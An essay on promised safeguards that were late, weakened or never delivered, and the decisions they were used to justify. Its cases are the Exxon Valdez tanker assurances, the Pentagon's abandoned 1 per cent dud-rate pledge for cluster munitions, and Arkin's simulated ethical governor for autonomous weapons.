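# Promised safeguards that were never built, and the decisions they were used to justify

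## What a promised safeguard is and how it comes to justify a decision

A promised safeguard is a protective device, system or procedure that someone offers as a reason for a decision before the safeguard exists or works. Governments and companies have relied on such promises when they bought weapons, put self-driving cars on public roads, licensed nuclear plants or declined to regulate a new technology. Some of these safeguards were delivered and worked. Others were late, weak or never delivered, but the decisions they had helped to justify stayed in force.

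### The tankers of Prince William Sound

In 1968 oil companies confirmed that Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast, held North America's largest oil field. They wanted to send the oil down an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez and then by tanker through Prince William Sound, which has large runs of salmon and herring. Opponents feared a spill. In 1972 Rogers Morton, the US Secretary of the Interior, told a congressional committee that "newly constructed American flag vessels" on the route would need a double bottom, a second layer of plating beneath the cargo tanks. The Los Angeles Times later quoted his testimony in *Grounding of Tanker Caps Lengthy Debate Over Risks*. Morton also assured critics that sophisticated electronic equipment would monitor the ships, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), a panel the state created after the wreck.

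The Senate split evenly on the pipeline in July 1973, Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour, and President Nixon signed the act that November. When oil began to flow in 1977, only a handful of the ships had double bottoms, and the Coast Guard had installed neither full-coverage radar nor any other electronic surveillance in the sound. On 24 March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez*, a single-hulled tanker, ran onto Bligh Reef and spilled 10.8 million gallons of crude oil.

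The promised safeguards here were double bottoms and electronic monitoring. A licensed decision is a deployment, purchase, grant, law or refusal to regulate for which someone gave the promised safeguard as a reason, in this case the act of Congress. Until the promised safeguard arrives, people depend on an interim safeguard, often a human supervisor. In Prince William Sound, the interim safeguard was a set of operating rules that required tankers to stay in fixed lanes and slow down for ice, and restricted sailing in high winds. A safeguard counts as delivered only when it is in operational use and performs as promised, which excludes announcements, prototypes and pilot projects.

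Morton's assurance covered only "newly constructed" tankers, so a fleet made up entirely of old ships would not have broken it. Alaskan regulators and environmental groups took it to mean a dedicated fleet with double bottoms throughout, twin propellers, and bow thrusters for tight manoeuvres. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies building the pipeline, did little to correct them, and its brochure promised tankers that were "thoroughly modern and unique". Morton's assurance was closer to an aspiration than to an engineering commitment, which comes with a specification, a deadline, money and people, a test of success and a consequence for failure.

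Promises of this kind go wrong in four ways. The promiser may never build the safeguard, may build only a prototype, may deliver it late or in a weaker form, or may build it and then withdraw it. The handful of double-bottomed tankers was a weaker form of what was promised, while the operating rules were put in place and then withdrawn. Walter Parker, who chaired the commission and had led the state's tanker task force in the 1970s, wrote that state-led oversight worked for two years, until the oil industry went to court and stopped the state from enforcing the rules. After that, he wrote, shippers stopped following them and the Coast Guard stopped enforcing them. The *Exxon Valdez* left the tanker lanes at sea speed to get around ice, which the original rules forbade. Withdrawal is probably the hardest of the four to notice, because the safeguard once existed and twelve years without a major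 accident looked like proof that it still did.

### How strong the link is

A promise can accompany a decision without having caused it. The evidence that it did is strongest when the decision-maker cites the safeguard as a reason, for example in the text of a law or a published justification. It is weaker when advocates cite the safeguard in the body that makes the decision, because the people who voted may have had other reasons. It is weakest when only critics connect the two, usually after something has gone wrong.

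Morton was an advocate speaking to the Congress that decided, so the pipeline belongs in the middle. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission made the stronger claim that promises "led" Alaska and Congress to approve the line. But the commission's own history gives plenty of other reasons. Construction unions wanted the jobs, the state government wanted to sell at world prices, and Nixon backed the route. In October 1973, between the Senate vote and the signature, Arab oil producers embargoed the United States, and by December the price of a barrel had gone from about $3 to more than $11. The Senate vote in July was tied, so any of the reasons senators already had could have tipped it, including Morton's assurance, and the commission's account doesn't show which one did.

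Hindsight is a further problem for critics who infer a cause afterwards. They pick the promise that failed out of everything said in favour of a project, and its wording tends to get stronger as it is repeated. Common Dreams' *Promises Broken by the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill, 25 Years Later* (2014), an opinion piece, says industry and government promised double-hulled tankers and "not one drop" spilled, and dropped every promise soon after approval. Morton's quoted sentence concerned double bottoms on new ships. The inference also assumes that the decision would have gone the other way without the promise. The Los Angeles Times' *Pipe Dreams*, an opinion piece from September 1989, asked a related question, whether the country would make the same choice again, and answered, "No one can say."

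Claims about the harm caused by a missing safeguard need the same care. Henry Marcus, who chaired a National Research Council study of double hulls, said a double hull would not have prevented the *Exxon Valdez* spill because the impact would have punctured both layers, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC: Double Hulls Not a Sure Cure for Tanker Spills*. That rules out the simplest account, in which the spill happened because the ship lacked a double hull. It does not settle how much oil a double bottom would have kept in, and its supporters had wanted it to limit leaks.

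### Why such promises persuade

Three bodies of work offer an explanation, and each fits a different part of the problem.

Sociologists of expectations study the effects that claims about the future have before anyone knows whether they are true. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, an idea he later developed with Arie Rip. People end up having to deliver what began as a nonbinding hope. The process starts when someone announces that a technology could do something valuable. Interested funders and users say what they would need from it, and those needs become specifications and milestones. Rivals see others investing and decide that they cannot stay out, as in the worldwide race for high-definition television, one of van Lente's cases.

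In this literature, "promise" means a picture of the future that draws investment in the present, rather than an undertaking that one party gives to another (Nerlich 2017). Morton's assurance was arguably both. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promoters have to make a promise both credible and legitimate, which they do by presenting the technology as the answer to an important social problem. A safeguard can supply that legitimacy to a project that would otherwise seem to cause such a problem.

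The tanker case shows that the theory is incomplete. The promise of Alaskan oil turned into requirements so thoroughly that the companies finished the pipeline even as its cost rose from $900 million to $9 billion, but the promise of double bottoms on the tankers mostly did not become a requirement. Once Congress had voted, nobody needed a double bottom to ship oil. A promise seems to become a requirement when someone with money cannot proceed until it is fulfilled, and this often stops being true of a safeguard as soon as the decision is made.

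The American sociologist Lee Clarke came to the subject through the same disaster. While researching the spill at the public library in Valdez, he found that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a former oil worker that the industry's plans read "like fantasy documents", and he built his 1999 book, *Mission Improbable*, around the phrase. Clarke argues that organisations write plans for disasters they cannot control, and that these plans have no chance of success but serve as symbols of order.

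His best evidence is the Alaskan planners' own figures. Of every 4,000 barrels spilled, they expected 400 to evaporate or weather away, skimmers to collect 1,000 and another 1,000 to disperse. They expected the remaining 1,600 to reach the shore, where crews would recover 1,500. In total, they planned to collect more than 60 per cent of the oil. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay written during BP's 2010 spill, Clarke counted 20 per cent as a success and said that no response on open water had ever achieved it. The planners had applied figures from small spills in sheltered water to a huge one, and regulators approved the plan.

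Two points in Guillén's (2001) review of the book apply to promised safeguards generally. Such plans let managers turn an uncertainty that nobody can measure into a risk that outsiders will accept. They also come out of struggles among companies, regulators, courts, protesters and the press, so it is a mistake to see them only as a trick by the powerful. Guillén complained that Clarke wavers on the most important question, whether fantasy documents merely do nothing or make disaster more likely by lowering vigilance. Guillén suspected that they make disaster more likely but thought the book had not shown it. Clarke's account fits safeguards that nobody could provide better than those that somebody found too expensive. Nobody knew how to clean up a large spill at sea, for example, but shipyards knew how to build a double bottom.

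The third explanation comes from climate policy. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, trace five phases of international targets, each with its own favoured technology. At Rio in 1992, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases, and hopes rested on nuclear power, energy efficiency and forests. Around the Kyoto summit of 1997, discussion turned to percentage cuts and a new promise, carbon capture and storage, which would cut a fossil power plant's emissions by up to 90 per cent. By Copenhagen in 2009, the target was a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and modellers had added bioenergy with carbon capture, in which power stations burn plants and bury the carbon those plants had absorbed. As targets shifted to carbon budgets and then to the temperature limits of the 2015 Paris agreement,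 reliance grew on removing carbon from the air later.

Delivery consistently lagged behind the promises. Britain's nuclear revival produced one additional plant. Carbon capture barely progressed beyond research facilities in the 2000s, and McLaren and Markusson still judged it negligible when they wrote.

McLaren and Markusson locate the mechanism partly in the computer models that informed policy. These models look for the cheapest route to a target and discount future costs, so removing carbon decades from now looks cheaper than cutting emissions today, and every promised technology allows a slower start. After that slow start, the target can't be met without the technology, which was first included in the model to save money. Researchers call the resulting loss of effort mitigation deterrence. McLaren and Markusson accept that everyone involved may have acted in good faith and that the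 delay may be apparent only in hindsight.

Their clearest example of a promise used to justify a decision is the "CCS-ready" power plant. They write that the prospect of carbon capture equipment helped companies keep building fossil plants without it. Most of the rest of their argument is inferred from a pattern, drawn largely from Britain. Governments that wanted to move slowly might have done so even without a technology to point to.

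### Whether a promised fix weakens support for other measures

Promising a safeguard may delay other action. Economists call this suspected effect moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a householder insured against fire may take less care to prevent one. Researchers have looked for it mainly in solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and their results are mixed.

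*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) sets out an economic model in which geoengineering lowers the carbon tax, which reduces the incentive to innovate. Under its baseline assumptions, deploying geoengineering keeps research on carbon removal lower than it would otherwise be until atmospheric carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million. In the model, though, the geoengineering works, and a mere promise of it might have a smaller effect.

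In experiments, people mostly do not behave this way. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans short texts on several topics to hide the study's subject. One group read about solar geoengineering, another read about ordinary emissions cuts, and a third read nothing about climate. Participants could donate a little money they had earned in a quiz to climate charities, and they could click through to petitions. They also stated their support for a carbon tax and their own plans to cut emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the statistical tests suggested that any effect was too small to matter.

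The earlier studies that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo summarise had conflicting results. Raimi and colleagues found that Americans who read about geoengineering supported emissions cuts less. Cherry and colleagues found more support for a carbon tax, Merk and colleagues found Germans more willing to pay for cuts, and Fairbrother found no change in willingness to pay taxes. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* also found no moral hazard in a group game where players could cut emissions or deploy solar geoengineering. *Carbon removal support is tempered by concerns* reports that some participants in British workshops expected early carbon removal to win people over to harder emissions cuts later.

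The main contrary evidence comes from a study of a related question. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, though only when nearly every firm in the industry had joined. This is closer to the situation of a regulator who hears that industry is dealing with the problem, and the sample included officials. But firms had already joined these programmes, so the study did not test promises of devices still to be invented.

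So the claim that promised fixes make the general public complacent looks weak, but the same claim about institutions is mostly untested. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* points out that institutions make many environmental decisions, and that their incentives can produce outcomes that surveys miss, even surveys of their own staff. The fact that Americans donate the same few pence after reading about geoengineering tells us little about a minister who needs a reason to approve a power station. What the minister said and signed is better evidence.

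### Five questions for any promised safeguard

The same five questions apply to a tanker, a cluster bomb or an AI model.

1. What did the promiser promise, and in what words?
2. Which decision cited the promise, and did the decision-maker cite it, or advocates in the deciding forum, or only critics afterwards?
3. What did the promiser deliver, and when?
4. What followed, and would the safeguard have changed it?
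5. What does the promiser say in defence? The pipeline's builders held that the normal precautions of the domestic tanker trade were enough, and in 1977 an Alyeska spokesman put the chance of a tanker spill in the sound at one in a million. Other promisers plead cost, or physics, or a promise narrower than the one their critics remember.

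## Cluster munitions and the one per cent dud rate promised for 2018

In June 2008 the US Department of Defense promised that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their small bombs unexploded. Unlike Rogers Morton's assurance about double bottoms, this promise included a figure and a date. The department dropped it thirteen months before the deadline.

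### What a dud rate measures

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in mid-air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode are called duds, and they can kill people decades later. The Red Cross estimates that 9 million to 27 million unexploded submunitions remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s, and that they have since caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

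The dud rate is the share of submunitions that fail to explode. Some manufacturers put it at 2 to 5 per cent, while mine clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022), a briefing for Congress. Much of the gap comes from where people count the duds. The US Army relied on acceptance tests, firing a sample from each production lot before taking delivery. It tested artillery shells only at mild temperatures, as congressional auditors reported in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993). In war, submunitions land in mud or catch in trees, and some have been in storage for many years.

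The M77, the submunition in the Army's M26 rocket, had little margin for such conditions. As it tumbled out of the rocket, a ribbon had to shake an arming screw loose within about a second and a half, because the bomblet then began to spin in a direction that could retighten the screw. It also had to hit the ground at an angle of roughly 65 to 90 degrees. Test staff who examined duds found that the screw had not fully loosened in about half of them, and that about a fifth had failed because they hit at a bad angle.

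Dud rates from the field have a weakness too, because clearance teams can count the duds on the ground but may not know how many submunitions were fired. GAO could not calculate a combat dud rate for the 1991 Gulf War because the Army had kept no usable data on either number.

The Pentagon's failure rates for cluster submunitions were inconsistent. It gave Congress a rate of 16 per cent for the M77 and later reported 5 per cent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006). Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon report that put the failure rate of the most common artillery submunitions at 3 per cent, and an Army study from July 2000 that put it at 14 per cent.

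Israel's M85 submunition failed far more often than advertised, despite having a self-destruct device. Its maker advertised a "hazardous dud" rate below 0.1 per cent. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid studied M85 strikes from the 2006 war in Lebanon and found that about 10 per cent of the submunitions had failed to explode, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026).

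### How many duds one salvo leaves

According to GAO, each M26 rocket carries 644 submunitions and soldiers generally fire a full launcher load of 12 rockets, so one salvo scatters 7,728 submunitions. Multiplying that total by the dud rate gives the number of duds left on the ground.

| Dud rate | Where the figure comes from | Duds from one salvo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit promised for use after 2018 | 77 |
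| 5% | Army goal for the rocket, and the later Pentagon figure | 386 |
| 16% | Earlier Pentagon report to Congress | 1,236 |
| 23% | Worst result among the lots available for the Gulf War, from rockets chilled to −25°F | 1,777 |

The promised limit would have greatly reduced the number of duds. In Iraq in 2003, at least two US artillery units fired 1,014 of these rockets between them, containing 653,016 submunitions. A dud rate of 16 per cent would have left about 104,000 duds, and a rate of 1 per cent about 6,500.

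Even a low failure rate can leave many live explosives if a weapon carries enough submunitions. The 2008 policy limited only the failure rate. According to a State Department cable, published by Scoop as *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), the service that designed the weapon decided how many submunitions it carried.

### A technological fix instead of a ban

In May 2008 more than 100 governments met in Dublin to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions. The United States stayed away, along with Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan. On 21 May Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told reporters that a ban would be impossible because the weapons had "a certain military utility". He preferred "technological fixes" that would make the munitions harmless after a conflict. He did not explain how such fixes might work, according to AFP's *US opposes cluster bomb ban, backs 'technological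 fixes'* (2008).

On 30 May, governments meeting in Dublin agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. The treaty exempts a few advanced designs that meet criteria such as having self-destruct and self-deactivating mechanisms. Arms Control Today's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* (2008) called these criteria more stringent than a 1 per cent failure rate.

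The Pentagon issued its own policy on 19 June, signed by Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense. The 1 per cent limit, which the Congressional Research Service describes as "unwaiverable", also covered sales and transfers to other countries. Until the deadline, a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region or mission, had to approve any use of less reliable weapons. The State Department cable attributed the ten-year wait to the time needed to develop and buy replacements. Each armed service would check its own compliance, including after use in the field.

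The promise was close to an engineering commitment, though it had no assigned funding. It had a specification, a deadline, a test of sorts and a consequence, since forces would have to stop using any munitions that fell short of the specification.

The promise is strongly linked to the decision because the people who made the decision cited it themselves. The U.S. Department of Defense's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) reports that officials regarded the policy as a "viable alternative" to a complete ban. The promise helped justify both staying out of the treaty and using the old stock for another decade, though it probably mattered more to the second. The United States had skipped the Dublin talks before it had a policy to offer, and it had other reasons for refusing to join. Mull had warned, for example, that a ban could keep American ships out of peacekeeping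 and disaster relief. The final treaty addressed much of that concern by letting members cooperate militarily with countries outside it.

There was still a serious military reason to keep cluster munitions. A single one can hit many targets spread over an area, so an army needs fewer guns and aircraft and exposes fewer crews to enemy fire. This helps most when a small force faces a large one. In the 1991 war Iraqi soldiers reportedly called the rockets "steel rain", and an Army manager told GAO that such weapons were considered to have saved many lives. American officials also argued that armies without cluster munitions would fire massed barrages of ordinary shells and rockets, which would probably destroy more infrastructure. But American submunitions killed at least 25 US military personnel in the 1991 war, and some units halted because they feared running into duds.

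The Cluster Munition Coalition attacked the policy at once. Its press release of July 2008, *U.S. Out of Step with Allies*, called it "unrestricted use for another decade" and argued that a limit on failure rates would not prevent unacceptable harm to civilians. "Unrestricted" was too strong, given the rule about commanders' approval. The objection to failure rates was better founded, since the M85's failure rate in the field had already proved far higher than its maker's figure.

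### What the Pentagon built before the deadline

The Pentagon had reason to know that the fix would be difficult. The Army had tried to reach a 1 per cent dud rate in a new guided rocket by adjusting the bomblet's fuze, but had missed it, and the military relaxed the requirement in November 2003. Since 2005, Pentagon rules had barred the department from buying new cluster munitions that failed more than 1 per cent of the time. In December 2008, six months after the new policy, the Army decided to stop buying the guided rocket's submunition warhead because up to 5 per cent of the bomblets were duds.

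Its replacement was a warhead with no bomblets. It scattered about 160,000 tungsten fragments, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and met the 1 per cent rule because it left nothing to explode later. The Army approved full-rate production in April 2015, more than three years before the deadline. The Air Force also had a compliant bomb with sensor-guided submunitions.

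The Pentagon delivered part of what it had promised, but in small quantities compared with the old stock. The Army planned to buy 18,072 of the new rockets. In 2006 it had held 369,576 M26 rockets, about 20 times as many. A guided rocket can do the work of several unguided ones, so the Army did not need to replace them one for one. Work on replacement howitzer shells was further behind. The US military began testing a new Israeli cluster shell, the M999, only in 2017, according to The Intercept.

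The Obama administration had meanwhile kept both its predecessor's position on the treaty and the 2008 policy. In 2009 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that the treaty's terms could not fully protect national security interests, and in November 2011 the administration announced that it would continue to carry out the policy.

### The memo of November 2017

On 30 November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memo that removed the deadline. The department would keep its existing cluster munitions until it had enough better ones to replace them, and combatant commanders could approve the use of the old stock in the meantime.

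The Congressional Research Service quotes at length the reasons Shanahan gave in his memo. He argued that cluster munitions were effective against massed forces and against targets whose exact position was unknown, and that they might cause less collateral damage than single-warhead weapons alone. He also wrote that potential adversaries had developed ways to limit American power since 2008, and he blamed "several years of budgets that under-invested in replacement systems". He later also cited a possible war with North Korea.

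Some of the old policy survived. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent standard or have "advanced features" that reduced the risk from duds, so weapons with a dud rate above 1 per cent could qualify. The armed services had to begin or continue budgeting for replacements from fiscal year 2019, and an annual review would check whether they were doing enough. The department replaced the deadline with an expectation of progress "as rapidly as industry can support". American officials still had confidence in the technology, and praised self-destruct mechanisms in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons.

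Ryan Boone, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, defended the change in the center's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*. He said that keeping the deadline would have created a "self-imposed capability gap" and that the memo allowed time to develop compliant weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) included the opposing view that the decision could embolden other countries to use cluster munitions.

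Boone's point about the gap is hard to dismiss for a military preparing to fight a large army. But the gap existed because the Pentagon had not bought enough replacements. New threats can explain why it wanted to hit wide areas, but not why it still needed old, unreliable weapons to do so nine years after the promise. The Pentagon draws up its budget request and Congress votes on it, so both share the blame for not putting enough money into meeting the promise.

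The wording was also weaker than it looked. Commanders could not make exceptions to an "unwaiverable" rule, but the Pentagon could still replace the memo that set it. The department had written the rule, would judge its own compliance and would suffer the consequences of failure, and it could cancel the whole arrangement without anyone else's approval.

The Army's earlier experience suggests that an enforceable limit can work better. It required the submunitions in its artillery shells to have a dud rate of 5 per cent or less and generally rejected lots that missed it. Of 1,649 lots, it accepted only four on a waiver, and the shells used in the Gulf War had tested at between 2 and 3.3 per cent. For the M26 rocket, 5 per cent was only a goal. More than half the lots in stock in August 1990 exceeded it, and nobody investigated the problem until December 1989, after five years of production.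 The comparison is imperfect because the Army heated or chilled some of the rockets before testing, but not the shells. Even so, the project manager told GAO that he could not reject rockets for their high dud rates because the government supplied the submunitions to the contractor.

### The transfers to Ukraine

In July 2023 President Biden decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was fighting a Russian invasion. More than two-thirds of NATO's members had banned the weapon (Miller, Copp and Baldor, *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine*, 2023). The Pentagon said it was considering only newer shells with a dud rate below 2.35 per cent (Defense Daily, *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*). Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC,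 2025), the annual survey by campaigners for the ban.

The claimed ceiling was more than twice the 2008 limit, which would have barred the transfers had it still applied, and more than twice the limit in US export law. In its spending act for fiscal 2008, Congress had restricted exports to cluster munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1 per cent, and it repeated the restriction in later acts, including the one for 2019. The 2010 act required the rate to hold "across the range of intended operational environments", not only on a test range.

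The number of duds the shells left in Ukraine is uncertain. An older American howitzer shell, the M483A1, holds 88 submunitions. It would leave about two duds at a dud rate of 2.35 per cent, and about twelve at the 14 per cent rate in the Army's study from 2000.

### Casualties, the treaty and a new shell in 2025 and 2026

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 recorded in 2024. This was the second-highest annual total since the Monitor began recording data, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), an aid organisation. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine.

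These figures do not measure the harm done by the missed deadline, because both Russia and Ukraine used cluster munitions and the totals do not separate American weapons from others. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), which draws on the latest Monitor, attacks caused 946 of the casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117. Even a dud rate of zero would therefore have prevented only about 11 per cent of that year's casualties. Duds matter far more over the long run, because they go on killing after a war ends. Unexploded remnants have caused about three-quarters of recorded casualties since the 1960s.

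The convention banning cluster munitions, which Washington rejected, has had mixed results. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave, saying that it needed every defensive weapon available, but Vanuatu joined in September, and the convention then had 112 members. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and campaigners have not confirmed any use by a country after it joined. The heaviest recent users, Russia and Ukraine, never joined.

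The Pentagon has started buying a weapon designed to meet its old promise. In September 2025 it ordered $210 million worth of XM1208 howitzer shells, a renamed version of the M999, from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company. The contract allows purchases of up to $829.1 million, according to HigherGov's award record, *W15QKN25D0031*. Each shell releases nine bomblets that burst in the air and are designed to have a dud rate below 1 per cent. An Army spokesman told The Intercept that the shell had passed all required tests, including those for compliance with the cluster munition policy.

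The smaller number of bomblets in the Army's new shell may protect civilians more than the lower dud rate does. At a 1 per cent dud rate, the new shells would leave about one dud for every 11 fired. If a tenth of the bomblets failed, as with the M85 in Lebanon, each shell would leave about one dud. That is fewer than the two or three left by an M483A1 at the Pentagon's own figure of 3 per cent. Nobody has published a failure rate for the new shell in combat.

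## The ethical governor for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's promise about cluster munitions depended on better fuzes. In 2006 the US Army began funding research into a more ambitious safeguard, software that would stop a robot from firing whenever the shot would break the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it an ethical governor. He and his students got a prototype working in a simulator, and the idea reached lawyers, a UN investigator and diplomats debating whether to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on.

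The two legal rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires armed forces to tell fighters from civilians and attack only the fighters. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Arkin's essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from about 2013, starts from humanity's "rather dismal record" of obeying the rules of war. He argues that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target because it need not protect itself. He adds that it feels no fear or anger and could combine data from many sensors faster than any soldier. It might also avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts a first impression, which may have led the crew of the USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

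### How the governor works

The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. It follows the same sequence of steps for each attack.

1. The robot's control software proposes to fire, and the governor intercepts the command.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". The sensors also give each target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which has to reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
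3. The governor checks the prohibitions. Each one describes a forbidden situation, for example an identified target close to a cultural landmark. Every prohibition must be false.
4. The governor checks the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must be true.
5. If the attack passes these checks, the governor searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm acceptably low.
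6. If the attack fails at any point, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator and the robot's planning software.

If λ is the certainty about the target, τ the threshold, F₁ to Fₘ the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, steps 2 to 4 come down to one condition:

λ ≥ τ, and not (F₁ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law. A soldier may lawfully attack an enemy without a specific order, but the governor blocks any attack that its orders do not require. The prohibitions that encode the laws of war are stored permanently, and two people must approve any change to them. The rules for a particular mission are stored temporarily. Each rule has a setting that makes it active or inactive, which could allow operators to override it.

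The search in the fifth step begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software tries each position from which that weapon would work and discards any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates what the designers called "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is still too high, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If there are no weapons left to try, it blocks the attack.

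The prototype limited collateral damage according to the importance of the target, rated from 1 to 5. It allowed none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration, along with the weapon statistics. In those statistics, a guided 500-pound bomb was 90 per cent effective against a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while the figures for a Hellfire missile were 20 per cent and 20 feet.

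The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings from the 500-pound bomb, and allowed the attack although it might kill the people in the taxi. The governor worked as intended, since proportionality permits some civilian deaths, but these deaths counted as acceptable only because of the numbers in an invented table.

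### What the Army's money produced

In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the system as an artificial "conscience". He wrote that the three-year project had met all its goals, which were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build an ethical code into a robot's controller. Neither goal required a weapon that worked outside a simulator, so Arkin delivered what he had promised the Army.

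The governor ran in MissionLab, software from Arkin's laboratory for planning and simulating robot missions. The team also built an advisor that dealt with who would be responsible for a robot's actions, and an "ethical adaptor" that used a computer model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour. According to the report, the grant supported the equivalent of about two full-time people: three graduate students at half time, an undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's time. A proof of concept in a simulator rates about 3 on the scale engineers often use for a technology's readiness, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation.

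Arkin acknowledged in his essay that the work was "far from" a solution anyone could field and called it "baby-steps". He thought that robots could ultimately follow the laws of war better than people do, "but not soon and not easily". In a chapter for a 2017 collection from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away", which puts the early end of his estimate in 2027. He was referring to ethical software for autonomous machines in general, including projects on undersea vehicles and care robots, and he described the whole field as basic research.

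By then Arkin's group had adapted the governor for medicine. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which makes it harder for their carers to tell how they feel. A small humanoid robot would step in when the relationship between patient and carer started to go wrong.

The governor was an aspiration, and its inventor described it as one. It had a detailed specification, but no deadline for use in the field, no budget beyond the research grant and no consequ
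ence if it was never delivered.

### The assumption about targets

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed the few working systems of this kind. They quote the governor's designers, who wrote in 2009 that accurate identification of targets was "a major assumption of this research". Accordingly, the test scenarios supplied the necessary information at the start, including that the people the simulated drone was observing were enemy soldiers and that they were in a cemetery. The tests therefore checked the governor's reasoning from correct facts, but did not show whether a robot could establish those facts in a war.

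The certainty threshold gives some protection, but only if the certainty estimates are reliable. If a drone's software gave a 95 per cent probability that a farmer carrying a spade was a gunman, the governor would treat him as a combatant and could approve the shot even if it applied every rule correctly.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban, gave an even harder example. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs up, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were only playing, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, Arkin's most persistent opponent, argued that such cues can be very subtle and that the circumstances in which force is wrong are endless.

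Arkin accepted much of this. He listed identifying targets, and people who are wounded or surrendering, among the "profound technological challenges" that remained. He expected robots to meet the standard first in wars between states and in narrow, well-defined situations. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the countries likely to field autonomous weapons first were mostly fighting insurgents who wore no uniform and lived among civilians. Civilians were hardest to recognise in those wars, and by Arkin's own account the governor would be least ready for them.

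The law provides no numbers for the table used in the proportionality search, so better sensors would not settle the search. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman called the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage "apples and oranges", and wrote that no accepted formula gives a definite answer in a specific case. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done, but a programmer would have to replace that judgement with fixed values before the mission began.

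### Who used the idea in the debate over a ban

Anderson and Waxman also made a detailed case against a ban, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). In an endnote they described Arkin's work as "perhaps the most ambitious" attempt to program distinction and proportionality, but in the main text they said engineers were "a long way off" from doing this well among civilians. For the near term they relied on simpler, hard rules that a responsible state could give its weapons to avoid the difficult judgements, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target.

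Their argument about the distant future depends more on something like the governor. They wrote that a ban on development would prevent anyone from learning whether machines could protect civilians better than soldiers do, and that supporters of a ban would have to accept responsibility for that loss. This links the promised safeguard to a refusal to prohibit the weapons, but only weakly, because the two scholars were writing for a think tank and had no power to decide. Instead of a treaty, they recommended national policies with declared standards, and cited the Pentagon's 2008 policy on cluster munitions as a precedent. The Pentagon abandoned that policy's deadline four years after they cited it.

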